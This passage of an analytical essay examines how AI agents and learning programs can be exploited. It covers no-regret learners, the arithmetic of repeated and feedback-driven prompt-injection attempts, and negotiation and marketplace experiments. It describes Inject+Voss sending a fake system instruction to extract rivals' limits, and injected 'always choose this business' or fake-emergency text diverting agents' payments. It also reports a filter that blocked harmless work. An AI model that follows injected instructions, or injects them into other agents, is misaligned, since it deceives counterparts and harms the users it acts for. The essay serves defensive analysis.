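Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also paired frozen programs with ones they had never played against. On a scale from 0 for competitive prices to 1 for monopoly prices, the average fell from 0.669 to 0.134. In an earlier study by Calvano and colleagues, newly paired programs kept learning and took tens of thousands of rounds to return to high prices. Replacing a pricing program may therefore end a profitable arrangement with a rival, which gives the owner a reason to keep the old one running.

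### Programs that learn during the contest

The mapping attack needs a victim that stays the same for several hundred rounds or more. A program that learns after every round doesn't, and theorists have studied whether this protects it. They usually measure a learner's success by its regret:

regret = the total that the best single action would have earned − the total that the learner earned

An algorithm is no-regret if its average regret per round approaches zero in a long contest, whatever the opponent does. This gives only limited protection against exploitation, because regret is measured against the best single action. An opponent can arrange a contest in which every fixed action does badly, and a learner that does equally badly then has no regret.

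Many no-regret algorithms are mean-based, meaning they nearly always choose the action with the best total payoff so far. An opponent who knows this can predict what they will do. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) shows how a seller can profit from such a buyer.

In their example, a seller offers one item per round. The item is worth 1/4 to the buyer in half of the rounds, 1/2 in a quarter of them and 1 in the remaining quarter. With a fixed price, the seller can earn at most 1/4 per round on average, or 300 over 1,200 rounds. Suppose instead that the seller gives the item away for the first 600 rounds and charges 1 for the last 600. The buyer keeps a separate running score for each of the three values:

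- When the item is worth 1, buying never loses money, so the buyer always buys.
- When it is worth 1/2, buying gains 1/2 each time in the first half and loses 1/2 each time in the second. The score for buying stays above zero until the very end, so the buyer keeps buying.
- When it is worth 1/4, buying gains 1/4 each time in the first half and then loses 3/4 each time. The score reaches zero after about 200 rounds at the high price, and the buyer stops.

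The buyer pays 1 in every round from 601 to 800, which earns the seller 200. The buyer also pays 1 in about half of the last 400 rounds, for another 200. The seller ends up with 400 instead of 300. More elaborate versions of the scheme can take almost all of the 600 that the items are worth to the buyer.

The buyer has no regret. When the item was worth 1/2 or 1/4, its gains and losses cancelled out, and it would have done no better by never buying or always buying. But when the item was worth 1/2, it would have done better by stopping earlier, as it did when the item was worth 1/4. Braverman and colleagues designed a learner that also makes this comparison, and a seller facing that learner can't earn meaningfully more than the best fixed price would bring.

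This auction is odd because the buyer has to offer more than the item is worth. A more natural auction with a falling minimum price still earns the seller 350 against a mean-based buyer that never bids above the item's value. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extended the stronger scheme to several buyers. These results may matter in practice, since research on Bing's advertising auctions found that most bidders behaved much like no-regret learners.

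### When learning does protect a program

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, studied the same problem in general two-player games. They compared the attacker's earnings with its Stackelberg value, the most it could earn by announcing a strategy in advance and letting the other player choose the best response. An attacker can get very close to this value against any no-regret learner by repeating one strategy. To earn more, it has to exploit how the learner learns.

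In one example game, the attacker makes one move for the first half of the rounds and another for the second. The learner's best response in the second half earns 1 per round, but the same response would have lost 1 per round in the first half. Because that response's total stays negative until the game ends, the learner settles on another that earns it nothing and gives the attacker 2 per round. The attacker averages about 1 per round over the game, although its Stackelberg value, the most it could average by committing to a fixed strategy, is 0.

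Deng and colleagues also proved that an attacker can't do much better than its Stackelberg value if the game is constant-sum (the players' gains always add up to the same amount), if the learner has only two actions, or if the learner has no swap regret. Swap regret measures how much better the learner would have done by playing a different action in all the rounds where it chose a particular one. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) explains that having no swap regret helps because the learner tracks each action separately. When it switches actions, it starts a new record, so losses from the first half no longer hide the best response in the second.

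Go is a constant-sum game, so a no-regret learner playing it would be safe in the long run. KataGo's frozen networks had no such protection because they didn't learn between games. *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) shows that even in zero-sum games, an opponent who knows the learner's update rule can stop it from making the most of the opponent's moves. The learner's total shortfall is at least the larger of C1/η and C2 × η × T, where T is the number of rounds, η is how strongly the learner reacts to each result, and C1 and C2 depend on the game. In a long contest, the average shortfall per round approaches zero if η shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, but not if the learner keeps η fixed to stay responsive.

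Markets often have features that weaken these guarantees. For example, advertisers usually have budgets, and *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026) finds that the usual method of preventing manipulation no longer ensures low regret when players can run out of money.

Other results favour the learner. An attacker needs to know what the learner is trying to achieve. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, proved that it can't always find out. They constructed two games that look identical to the attacker but differ in what the learner earns. Whatever the attacker does, some no-regret learner can keep it well below its Stackelberg value in one of them. The attacker can succeed if it knows enough about the update rule to work out the learner's payoffs within a small part of the contest. For instance, Arslantas, Yuceel and Sayin (2024), in *Strategizing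 against Q-learners*, assumed that the attacker knew its opponents' learning algorithm.

An attacker also has less control when it faces more than one learner. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two learners in which the attacker earns less than its Stackelberg value. Predictable learners also sometimes gain along with the opponent, as TES did when its attacker maximised joint profit. This is partly why *Mean-based algorithms* (2026) uses the term "predictable" for them rather than "exploitable".

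An opponent that learns can still be exploited if it learns too slowly. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, simulated markets where customers always buy from the cheaper seller. Learners that saw only their own profits took between 100,000 and 10 million rounds to settle near competitive prices, and language-model agents earned more than these learners by undercutting them in the meantime. That advantage largely disappeared against learners that used the rival's price to calculate what every possible price would have earned. Two learners of that kind settled within 10,000 rounds.

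However, owners don't always want the fastest learner. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026) shows that in some markets, a program that cuts its price quickly makes its rival do the same, which ends a profitable period of high prices for both. In one example, a firm whose rival has a learning speed of 1 does best with a speed of about 0.91, and choosing that slower speed would keep the firm predictable for longer.

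### The time an attacker has

Whether an exploit is worth finding depends mainly on how long it takes to find and use compared with how long the victim stays vulnerable. Let F be the number of days needed to find the exploit and L the number of days until a change in the victim breaks it. If the attacker spends k per day while searching and earns g per day afterwards, its total profit is:

g × (L − F) − k × F

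The exploit therefore pays if L is greater than F × (1 + k/g).

Rocher and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic sellers on Amazon change prices hundreds to thousands of times a day. By a rough calculation, the longest of the three maps in the pricing experiment would take just under two days to complete at 1,000 changes a day, and almost five years at one change a day. At the faster rate, if the victim retrained once a week, the attacker would have about five days to use the map and would profit unless a day of mapping cost more than about three times what a day of exploiting earned. If the victim retrained every night, the attacker would never finish the map.

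Real changes may come without warning. If they happen at random, L days apart on average, the chance that a search lasting F days finishes before the victim changes is e^(−F/L). With weekly changes on average, a two-day search finishes in time about 75% of the time and a two-week search about 14% of the time.

An attacker with a copy of the victim can do most of the search for an exploit before the contest starts. Training the cyclic adversary would take roughly three weeks on 100 processors, and it wouldn't have to play its eventual opponent during that time. A seller mapping a rival's live prices can't speed up the search this way, because it has to wait for the rival to respond.

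An exploit can survive frequent updates. A firm might retrain its program every night and still leave the same flaw in place for years.

### How long trading advantages last

The best-known evidence from real markets comes from R. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff (2016). *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* followed 97 patterns that academic papers had found to predict share returns. Profits from trading on them were 26% lower between the end of the original data and publication, and 58% lower after publication. Some of the original profits were probably luck, which would explain much of the first drop. McLean and Pontiff attribute the further decline to investors who learned about the patterns and traded on them.

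On average, then, a published advantage shrank by more than half but didn't disappear. The remainder may be too small to use. In *Zeroing in on the Expected Returns of Anomalies* (2023), Andrew Chen and Mihail Velikov examined 204 patterns and estimated that, after accounting for trading costs, publication and modern trading technology, an investor could expect an average return of only about 0.04% per month.

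*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim, 2015) studied moments when two investments tracking the same American share index had inconsistent prices. As competition made traders faster, the median opportunity shortened from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the typical profit per opportunity barely changed. The fastest traders therefore still earned money, while a slow attacker would have found nothing.

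Anyone who noticed these advantages could use them, so competition reduced them all. An exploit against one firm's program can stay secret, which keeps other traders from competing for it. The trick against Timber Hill's program worked for months, even though two people had found it independently. Secret exploits are less likely to appear in data, so we know much less about how long they usually last.

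### How long language models stay the same

A language model's weights normally stay fixed between releases. What it reads during a conversation affects its answers but doesn't change the weights. Companies that build products on these models can often choose a dated version and keep using it. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, for example, was generally available to developers for about 22 months, from March 2024 to January 2026.

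An agent built on a fixed version of a model can still change, because its operator may rewrite its instructions, add a filter or remove a tool at any time. Any of these changes can block an attack. If the operator changes nothing, the agent is close to a frozen victim, and an attacker who needs a few days to find text that works could have months to use it.

Updating a model doesn't reliably remove an exploit. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A well-known jailbreak worked much less often on the June version of GPT-4, but almost as often as before on the June version of GPT-3.5. Switching suppliers may not remove a weakness either, since many prompt injections also work on other companies' models. GPT-6 Astra improved after training aimed at injections, so its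 improvement isn't evidence that routine updates help.

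## Do attackers outside games get easier access and more attempts?

Against Leela Zero, a Go program it had never trained against, the cyclic adversary won only 6.1% of its games. That is a poor result in a match, but at that rate an attacker who could play 50 games and needed to win just one would succeed about 96% of the time. Many attackers outside games can also try repeatedly, choose whom to attack and keep whatever they get. However, they face obstacles that KataGo's attackers didn't, and the first is getting access to the system they want to attack.

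### Rehearsing on a copy

KataGo's attackers could practise on their own copy of the program for as long as they liked. Gleave and colleagues point out that an attacker who can query a sufficiently similar program doesn't need the victim itself.

Outsiders' access to real agents varies a lot. Many commercial agents are available to anyone with a subscription, so an attacker can connect one to their own inbox and send it malicious emails. This test includes the product's hidden instructions and tools, and lacks only the victim's messages and files. However, the provider can monitor it, whereas it can't monitor tests on a downloaded model. Outsiders can't run a trading firm's private program, so attackers have worse access to it than attackers in Go have to their targets.

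Rehearsing an attack on a different model works best if that model is hard to fool. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), attacks that had worked on GPT-5 also worked on other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for attacks that had worked on DeepSeek-R1, a less robust model. Dziemian and colleagues saw the same pattern in their contest and published 95 attacks on Qwen3 VL that had failed on every closed model.

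Attackers can also practice on older versions of a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released that September, describes a test of browser agents against attacks that testers had developed on the earlier Claude Opus 4.7. Against Fable 5.1, 2.64% of attempts still succeeded without the extra safeguards, and none succeeded with them.

These experiments changed the model but kept the task the same. A real attacker would often have to guess the task as well, and might first need to find out the name of a tool or the ID number of a particular email. So the transfer rates are a poor guide to attacks on a stranger's agent, and are probably too high.

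### How attempts add up

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the result of one attempt has no bearing on the next. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 3.5% of attempts succeed, 50 attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success. If only 1% succeed, 300 attempts give a 95% chance. At the rates in the 2026 contest, an attacker would need 8 attempts for an even chance of succeeding against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 139 against Claude Opus 4.5. A program could easily make the extra 131 attempts, though they would take much longer for a person typing attacks by hand.

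Attackers can also make many attempts at once. Anthropic gives the example of one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes, each handled by an AI agent. If the email had an independent 0.1% chance of fooling each agent, the attacker would have a 63% chance of at least one success. But if all the agents run the same model in much the same way, they may nearly all respond alike, which makes the attacker more likely to fool none of them and also more likely to fool nearly all of them.

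A failure too rare to appear in a small test may appear regularly among billions of requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each test query would produce a given bad behaviour. The highest probabilities they observed rose predictably as they added queries, which let them forecast failures for up to a thousand times more queries than they had tested. Developers can use such forecasts to fix some failures before release. But an attacker who searches for the worst query will probably find it sooner than a forecast based on ordinary queries suggests.

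### When attempts aren't independent

Real tests depart from the formula in both directions. In the screen-based test that VentureBeat reported, 17.8% of single attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded. If attempts were independent, a breach would be practically certain long before the 200th, but the actual breach rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%. Anthropic reports a similar gap for Claude Opus 5 in coding tasks. Shade, an automated attacker built by Gray Swan, made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, and 2.68% of the attempts succeeded. The formula predicts at least one success in practically every scenario, but Shade succeeded in 27 of the 40.

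This is probably because some targets are much easier than others. Suppose each attempt has a 7% chance of working on half of all agents and no chance on the other half. The average is 3.5%, as in the earlier example, but 50 attempts on a randomly chosen agent have a 49% chance of at least one success instead of 83%. Attacks on easy targets tend to succeed early, so the later attempts are mostly wasted on hard ones.

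*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) discusses a pattern that researchers have found in repeated jailbreak attempts. If s(k) is the average success rate after k attempts, then:

−log s(k) ≈ a × k^(−b)

The constants a and b are fitted to the data. Fitting this curve to the two figures for Opus 4.6 gives a b of about 0.37. Reaching a 90% success rate would then take roughly 1,800 attempts, compared with 12 if attempts were independent. Two points can't show that the curve is right for this test, but they illustrate how slowly the success rate may climb toward 90%.

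*LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes a public contest to fool an email assistant. Teams that eventually succeeded first made an average of 89 failed submissions against a text classifier, 159 against a detector called TaskTracker and 506 against a language model acting as judge. These averages leave out the teams that never succeeded. Against the classifier, the standard deviation was 426, nearly five times the average. It would have been about equal to the average if every submission had had the same independent chance of success, so teams or their methods must have differed greatly.

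Many attempts may contain few new ideas. Zorz (2026) warns in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that a large collection of attacks may repeat the same one many times, and reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack.

Feedback, by contrast, raises the success rate, because an attacker who learns from failures improves with each attempt. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with prompt injections that came mostly from live websites. The researchers first tried the original text on each of 1,024 tasks. If it failed, one language model worked out why and another rewrote the attack, for up to 64 attempts in all. The forecast in the table applies the formula for independent attempts to the success rate of the original text.

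| Model | Original text | Forecast for 64 attempts | Result with rewriting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 32% | 78.81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 85% | 92.87% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 32% | 95.41% |

The success rate of a single attempt was a poor predictor of what a persistent attacker could do. The original text succeeded about four times as often against Sonnet 5 as against GPT-5.5, but Sonnet 5 resisted rewritten versions much better.

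The attacker in this experiment could see how the agent had failed and reset everything to the same state before trying again. Someone attacking a stranger's agent usually can't do this unless they rehearse on a copy. The low success rates in the second column may be closer to what happened on the live websites, where people had to write the text in advance without knowing whether it would work.

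### The price of another attempt

Attempts may cost money, and a failed one may get the attacker banned. Let a be the cost of an attempt, c the cost of opening an account, and d the chance that an attempt fails and leads to a ban. The attacker needs 1/p attempts on average and loses d/p accounts along the way, so the expected cost of the first success is:

a/p + c × (1 + d/p)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of attempts succeed, 5% lead to a ban and each attempt costs 10 cents. The first success then costs about $40 if a new account costs $5, and about $3,010 if a new account costs $500. An attacker who can't replace a banned account has only a 17% chance of ever succeeding.

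Being able to get new identities easily can matter more to an attacker than being able to make attempts easily. Anyone can email an agent from a new address without having an account with the company that runs it. Opening a brokerage account usually requires proof of identity, which makes a ban from a stock market much harder to get around.

There is little direct evidence on how easily attackers replace banned accounts. Anthropic simulated political influence campaigns in which a model could create or acquire social media accounts, while the platforms banned some of them and limited how often the others could act. A version of Claude Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 in two scenarios, while the fully trained version refused the task. These scores suggest that a current model can keep a campaign going despite bans, at least in a simulation. The test can't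 show what accounts cost on real platforms or how well those platforms check identities.

Defenders can also learn from failed attempts. A company that notices 50 strange emails can block the next one, whereas the cyclic adversary's thousands of early losses alerted nobody.

### Choosing the target and the moment

KataGo's attackers deliberately chose a hard target. An attacker who wants money would look for an easy one, and success rates vary widely between targets. In Gray Swan's prompt-injection tests, an attacker with 15 attempts at a scenario had a 1.0% chance of success against Fable 5.1. Anthropic reports rates of 24% to 53% for most other companies' models. Some rivals are harder targets, with Anthropic reporting 9.2% for the best of them and OpenAI reporting 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra on a similar set of attacks.

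The same arithmetic applies to firms. If each of 20 firms independently has a 10% chance of running a program with a usable flaw, there is an 88% chance that at least one of them does. An attacker who can check all 20 will therefore probably find a victim, even though each firm can reasonably think itself fairly safe. This only helps attackers who don't mind which firm they attack, and the worst-defended firm may have little worth taking.

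Attackers can also wait for good conditions. Someone using the altered price feed that Nehemya and colleagues tested could have skipped the week of sharp market falls, when the attack worked worst, whereas every game in the KataGo tests counted toward the results.

### Taking a little

Outside games, an attacker may benefit from a partial success, which can also be easier to achieve. In Go, a player who captures 20 stones but loses by half a point gets nothing. Chen and colleagues separated attacks that only had to change what the agent told its user from those that had to change something in an application. Against Sonnet 5, the first kind eventually succeeded on 40.57% of tasks and the second on 7.90%. For GPT-5.5, the rates were 81.43% and 28.52%. The gap was much smaller for Kimi K2, at 97.00% and 91.41%.

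A changed answer can be enough to sell someone the wrong product. A small theft is easier to hide, but the gains still have to cover the attacker's costs. The roughly $10 that Wang and Saxena expected from deceiving one trading agent wouldn't cover the $40 in the example above.

### Are the victims weaker than KataGo?

Few deployed agents dominate their fields the way KataGo dominates Go. Fable 5.1 set records on several outside benchmarks, but Anthropic still judged the model well below its own human researchers and engineers. People who are better than an agent at its job can beat it with ordinary skill, so they may not need an exploit. This may not last, given how quickly models are improving.

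But greater ability doesn't necessarily make agents harder to exploit. In a coding test with a stronger version of Shade, 90.93% of attempts succeeded against Opus 5 and 19.47% against Sonnet 5, a mid-range Anthropic model. Older models answered some of the requests sent to Opus 5, which may account for part of the gap, but some of Shade's attacks also succeeded against Opus 5 itself. These results fit those of the 2026 contest.

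### What caution costs

Tseng and colleagues saw it as an advantage of Go that a program can become robust without giving up ordinary skill. This is harder for an agent that reads web pages, because harmless pages also contain many instructions, such as button labels and help text.

Chen and colleagues asked models to pick out pages containing an injection. Given the pages' HTML, GPT-6 Astra caught about 97% of the attacks but also flagged 14% of the harmless pages. Claude Opus 5.5 caught about 80% of the attacks and flagged 4% of the harmless pages. If one page in 1,000 contained an attack, Astra would raise nearly 150 false alarms for each attack it caught.

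Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the agent does. Let f be the share of pages with an attack that would work, r the share of attacks the filter catches, L the loss from a successful attack, w the share of harmless pages the filter wrongly blocks, and g the value of reading a harmless page. The filter pays for itself if:

f × r × L > (1 − f) × w × g

With one attack per 1,000 pages, a loss of $1,000 per attack and Astra's error rates, the filter is worth using only if a harmless page is worth less than about $6.80 to the user. The filter is much more useful for an agent that can empty a bank account than for one that looks up recipes, because an attack can cause a larger loss.

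Better detectors can reduce this drawback. Chen and colleagues trained a small model on pairs of pages that differed only in whether they contained an injection. On HTML, it caught about 98% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1.35% of harmless pages. Its training and test pages came from the same collection, so it would probably do worse against new kinds of attack. Agents could also make better use of their existing ability to detect attacks. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection during a task, it identified the injection as an attack when asked separately.

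Caution about misuse by users has a similar drawback. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor, but also refused more legitimate ones. For Fable 5.1, the company deliberately set its cybersecurity filter to block some harmless work. The filter passes blocked requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8, which received about 64% of requests in the test with the stronger Shade. Shade succeeded in 56.87% of its attempts, always through the older model. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The two models' results aren't directly comparable because the filter determined which requests each received, but a precaution against misuse by users does seem to have made the system more vulnerable to Shade's attacks.

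Adding a check for injected instructions cut Shade's success rate from 56.87% to 12.80%, but Shade still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios, down from 38. Shade had trained on these same scenarios and could make 200 attempts at each, which is far more help than most real attackers would have.

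## What happens when language-model agents trade with each other?

Trade is general-sum, meaning that both sides can gain or both can lose, and this limits what an exploiter can take. A buyer who dislikes a price can shop elsewhere, whereas a Go player who quits loses the game. Suppose a bicycle is worth v to a buyer and c to a seller, and they agree on a price p. The buyer gains v − p and the seller gains p − c, so together they gain v − c at any price. If they can't agree, neither gains anything.

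If a bicycle is worth $90 to a buyer and $40 to a seller, a sale gives them $50 to divide. Even a perfect bargainer can't gain more than that by selling to a buyer who refuses to pay over $90. If another shop sells an equally good bicycle for $60, the seller can gain at most $20.

This protection fails if an agent accepts a deal that is worse than no deal, or if somebody deceives it about the bicycle or the other shop. Language-model agents have made both mistakes in experiments.

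### Agents that accept bad deals

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models haggle over real electronic devices, vehicles and homes. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. The seller knew the wholesale price and tried to maximise its profit, while the buyer had a budget and tried to get the lowest price. Nobody trained or instructed a model to exploit a particular opponent.

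Some buyers still agreed to prices above their budgets, and some sellers sold below cost. *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, gives the example of a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally cost $1,000, but whose agent bought it for $900. Buyers with large budgets also gave in sooner, although their instructions were to get the lowest possible price. A seller who could find out buyers' budgets would therefore know which buyers to overcharge.

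More capable models seem to make fewer of these mistakes. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports on 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each one, a buyer and a seller negotiated a quantity and a payment for a product, and only the buyer knew how strong demand was. The least capable models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for mid-range models and zero for the flagships.

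The prompts gave these models the exact formulas for their profits. A real purchasing agent often won't have such formulas, but when it does, an ordinary program can calculate the profit and block a losing contract before the agent signs it.

### What ruthless bargaining costs

A seller who asks a higher price earns more from each deal but makes fewer deals. If the buyer accepts price p with probability q, and the seller's cost is c, the seller's average gain per attempt is q × (p − c). A seller who gains $30 on half of all attempts averages $15, while one who gains $20 on nine attempts in ten averages $18.

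*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025; published in PNAS in 2026) reports the same trade-off in a contest with 180,098 negotiations. The 278 participants wrote instructions for negotiating agents, and each agent met every other agent twice. In the final round, the agents negotiated the price of a chair, a rental contract and an employment contract. The organisers scored each agent on the value it claimed for itself, the value both sides created together, how quickly they finished and the impression it left on its counterpart.

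Agents with warm, sympathetic instructions did better overall because they reached more deals, though they got slightly worse terms on rentals and jobs than colder agents did. Dominant agents got better terms but reached fewer deals. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent called The Art of the Deal, whose author told it to win by ruthless tactics without regard for fairness. Other agents routinely walked away, so it struggled to claim much value.

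These results are correlations, because participants chose how warm to make their agents, and people who wrote friendly instructions may also have written better ones in other ways. Aggressive bargaining can also earn more when a refusal isn't final. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), 216 people, several language models and purpose-built statistical agents played the same bargaining games. The statistical agents earned the most by making aggressive offers that others often rejected, while the language models were more conservative.

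### An agent that asked for its rivals' secrets

In the negotiation contest, an agent called Inject+Voss got its opponents to reveal how far they would go. It sent its opponent a fake system instruction to list three offers, from the opponent's opening offer to its best and final one, and falsely promised that Inject+Voss wouldn't see the answer. Whenever the opponent later proposed anything worse than its best offer, Inject+Voss asked, "how am I supposed to do that?" The question comes from Chris Voss, who wrote a popular book on negotiation.

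Inject+Voss was among the best agents at claiming value, but it ranked in the bottom 12% for counterpart satisfaction, which lowered its overall result. NegoMate, which worked out its goals, priorities and walk-away points before each of its nearly 400 negotiations, won.

Of the agents in these experiments, Inject+Voss comes closest to an adversarial policy. Its message exploited a weakness of language models, and Vaccaro and colleagues doubt that the tactic would work on people. But its author aimed it at language models in general and didn't train it to beat a particular victim.

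The contest's average rankings aren't enough to apply the non-transitivity test to Inject+Voss. The researchers released the transcripts, so someone could look for cycles in the results, but these would be noisy because each pair met only twice in each scenario. Rerunning the contest without the fake instruction would be more informative. If Inject+Voss then became a mediocre negotiator, its success must have come from the injection.

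Inject+Voss's low satisfaction score hurt it only because the organisers counted satisfaction. Language models produced the satisfaction ratings, which correlated moderately with people's ratings (0.576, where 1 is perfect agreement). All the negotiations were one-off, so a resentful counterpart could not refuse a later deal. Someone selling a used car to a stranger might be happy with a strategy that gets a good price but annoys the buyer.

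### Stronger models usually get better prices

Most of the unequal results in these markets look like ordinary differences in skill. In the consumer negotiations run by Zhu and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 got the best prices as both buyer and seller, and the much older GPT-3.5 got the worst. As a seller, GPT-4.1 made 13.3 times as much total profit as GPT-3.5. Among versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the larger ones generally got better deals in both roles.

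The choice of model mattered more for the seller than for the buyer. When GPT-3.5 was the buyer, the average discount varied by 14.9 percentage points depending on which model was selling, compared with only 2.6 points across buyers when GPT-3.5 was the seller. According to Stanford HAI, buyers with weaker agents tended to pay about 2% more than they would have in an even match.

The consistent ranking of models suggests that the higher-ranked ones bargain better, and it gives no sign of an exploit. But the ranking depends on the measure. The o3 model got excellent prices but closed relatively few deals, which held down its total profit. Any test for non-transitivity in a market therefore needs a measure chosen in advance, because a model may beat another on price and lose to it on profit.

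Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used trades of real goods to test differences between models. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees told Claude what they wanted to sell and buy, and received $100 each to spend. Their agents then traded for a week without consulting them. In the version of the market where deals were binding, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods in person.

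Anthropic also ran three parallel markets. In two of them, it randomly gave some people Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, and others Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more and bought it for $2.45 less, which are sizeable differences given an average price of about $20. One broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

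People hardly noticed the difference between the two models. They rated the fairness of Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06 on a seven-point scale, where 4 was perfectly fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A person with a weak agent may therefore lose money for a long time without looking for a better one.

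Project Deal showed no sign of a weak specialist beating a stronger agent. Instructions to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of the people who gave them. But the agents represented colleagues who had volunteered, and Anthropic didn't try to make the market adversarial, so the experiment can't show what would have happened if someone had spent the week developing an attack on Haiku.

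### When the more capable agent loses

A capable model can also be a poor bargainer. In Liang and Xu's supply-chain negotiations, the more capable model usually won a larger share of the gains when both models came from the same company, but this pattern did not hold between companies. Alibaba's Qwen flagship was highly capable but kept only 27% of the gains when selling to other companies' flagships. Google's Gemini kept 48% as a seller and won 67% as a buyer.

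Qwen's sellers also did badly against copies of themselves. They kept an average of 30%, compared with 50% for Gemini and 60% for OpenAI's models when those negotiated with their own copies. So Qwen probably concedes a lot as a seller whoever the buyer is, and its opponents didn't need a special trick, even though this looks at first like a specialist beating a stronger agent. The 30% is an average over three Qwen models that varied widely, so the flagship's own figure may be different.

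Instructions had an even larger effect. Most of the variation in how agents divided the gains came from how patient the prompt told them to be. An agent that believes delay hurts it accepts less to finish sooner, which is reasonable if the belief is true. So an operator can make a strong model bargain badly by giving it the wrong instructions.

*Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, November 2026) describes a tournament between language models and programs built only to negotiate, held in a simulated freight market where carriers move goods for shippers. The nine purpose-built programs used methods ranging from fixed rules to reinforcement learning, and none of them learned during the tournament. Every shipper negotiated with every carrier at the same time, for up to 12 turns. A matching procedure then paired shippers with carriers, so an agent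 could agree on a price and still lose the business to a rival with a better offer. Success was measured by profit.

The researchers ran nine language models with 1 to 72 billion parameters through the same market. They compared each one's profits with those of the two strongest purpose-built programs. The language models did significantly worse in 32 of 36 comparisons and significantly better in none.

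The winning programs were better than the language models at negotiating freight, though nobody had trained them against language models. They can only negotiate, while a language model can also write code and explain a contract, but non-transitivity concerns only skill at the contest itself. The comparisons were between agents in the same role, such as two carriers competing for work, so they don't show that the programs tricked the language models into bad deals.

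The language models were open models that fit on a single workstation, far behind the best available in late 2026. One of them, deepseek-r1:70b, found a partner only 2.5% of the time because it kept taking longer than the 90-second limit to answer. Another, llama3.3:70b, had the highest average profit of the 12 participants on the shippers' side, though its lead wasn't statistically significant. A tournament with current models might well turn out differently.

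The purpose-built programs had weaknesses too. One, trained by reinforcement learning in isolated negotiations, beat all eight rivals when carriers were scarce. When shippers were scarce and it had to compete for their business, it found a partner in 16% of negotiations, down from 62%. A change in supply and demand was enough to make it fail, without an opponent exploiting it.

De Avila-Armenta and colleagues also describe a simple specialist that did beat more sophisticated programs. MiCRO, a strategy that neither learns nor models its opponent, outperformed the strongest entries from four editions of an annual negotiation contest by exploiting regularities in the contest's scenarios. This exploit might earn nothing in a market with different rules.

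### Fake awards and fast offers

Researchers at Microsoft (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested deception directly in *Magentic Marketplace*, which simulated markets for Mexican restaurants and building contractors. Language models acted for both customers and businesses, and the larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer's agent searched for businesses, asked them questions, received offers and paid for one. It succeeded if it found everything the customer wanted at the lowest price.

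The researchers then added misleading text to some businesses' descriptions:

| Tactic | What the description contained |
| --- | --- |
| Authority | Invented awards and certificates |
| Social proof | Invented reviews and customer numbers |
| Fear | Warnings of food poisoning at nearby restaurants |
| Basic injection | An instruction always to choose this business |
| Strong injection | A fake emergency notice saying that rivals were closed or under investigation |

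Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted all five tactics almost completely. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them, although the strong injection had some success against Gemini. GPT-4o and two smaller open models were much more vulnerable, and injections often diverted all their payments to the dishonest business.

The strong injection weakens the buyer's ability to walk away. In the bicycle example, the buyer need not pay more than $60 because one shop sells at that price. A buyer who believes that this shop has closed might pay up to $90. The fear tactic works similarly, while fake awards and reviews make the buyer overestimate what it is getting.

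These tests identify an exploit more clearly than a negotiation tournament does, because the researchers also ran the market with honest descriptions. When only the description changes, better food or lower prices can't explain an increase in payments to the business. This comparison can replace the non-transitivity test in markets where nobody can say which agent is generally stronger. But the researchers used the same few texts on every model and didn't revise them after failures, so Sonnet 4.5's good result is weak evidence of how it would fare against an adaptive attack.

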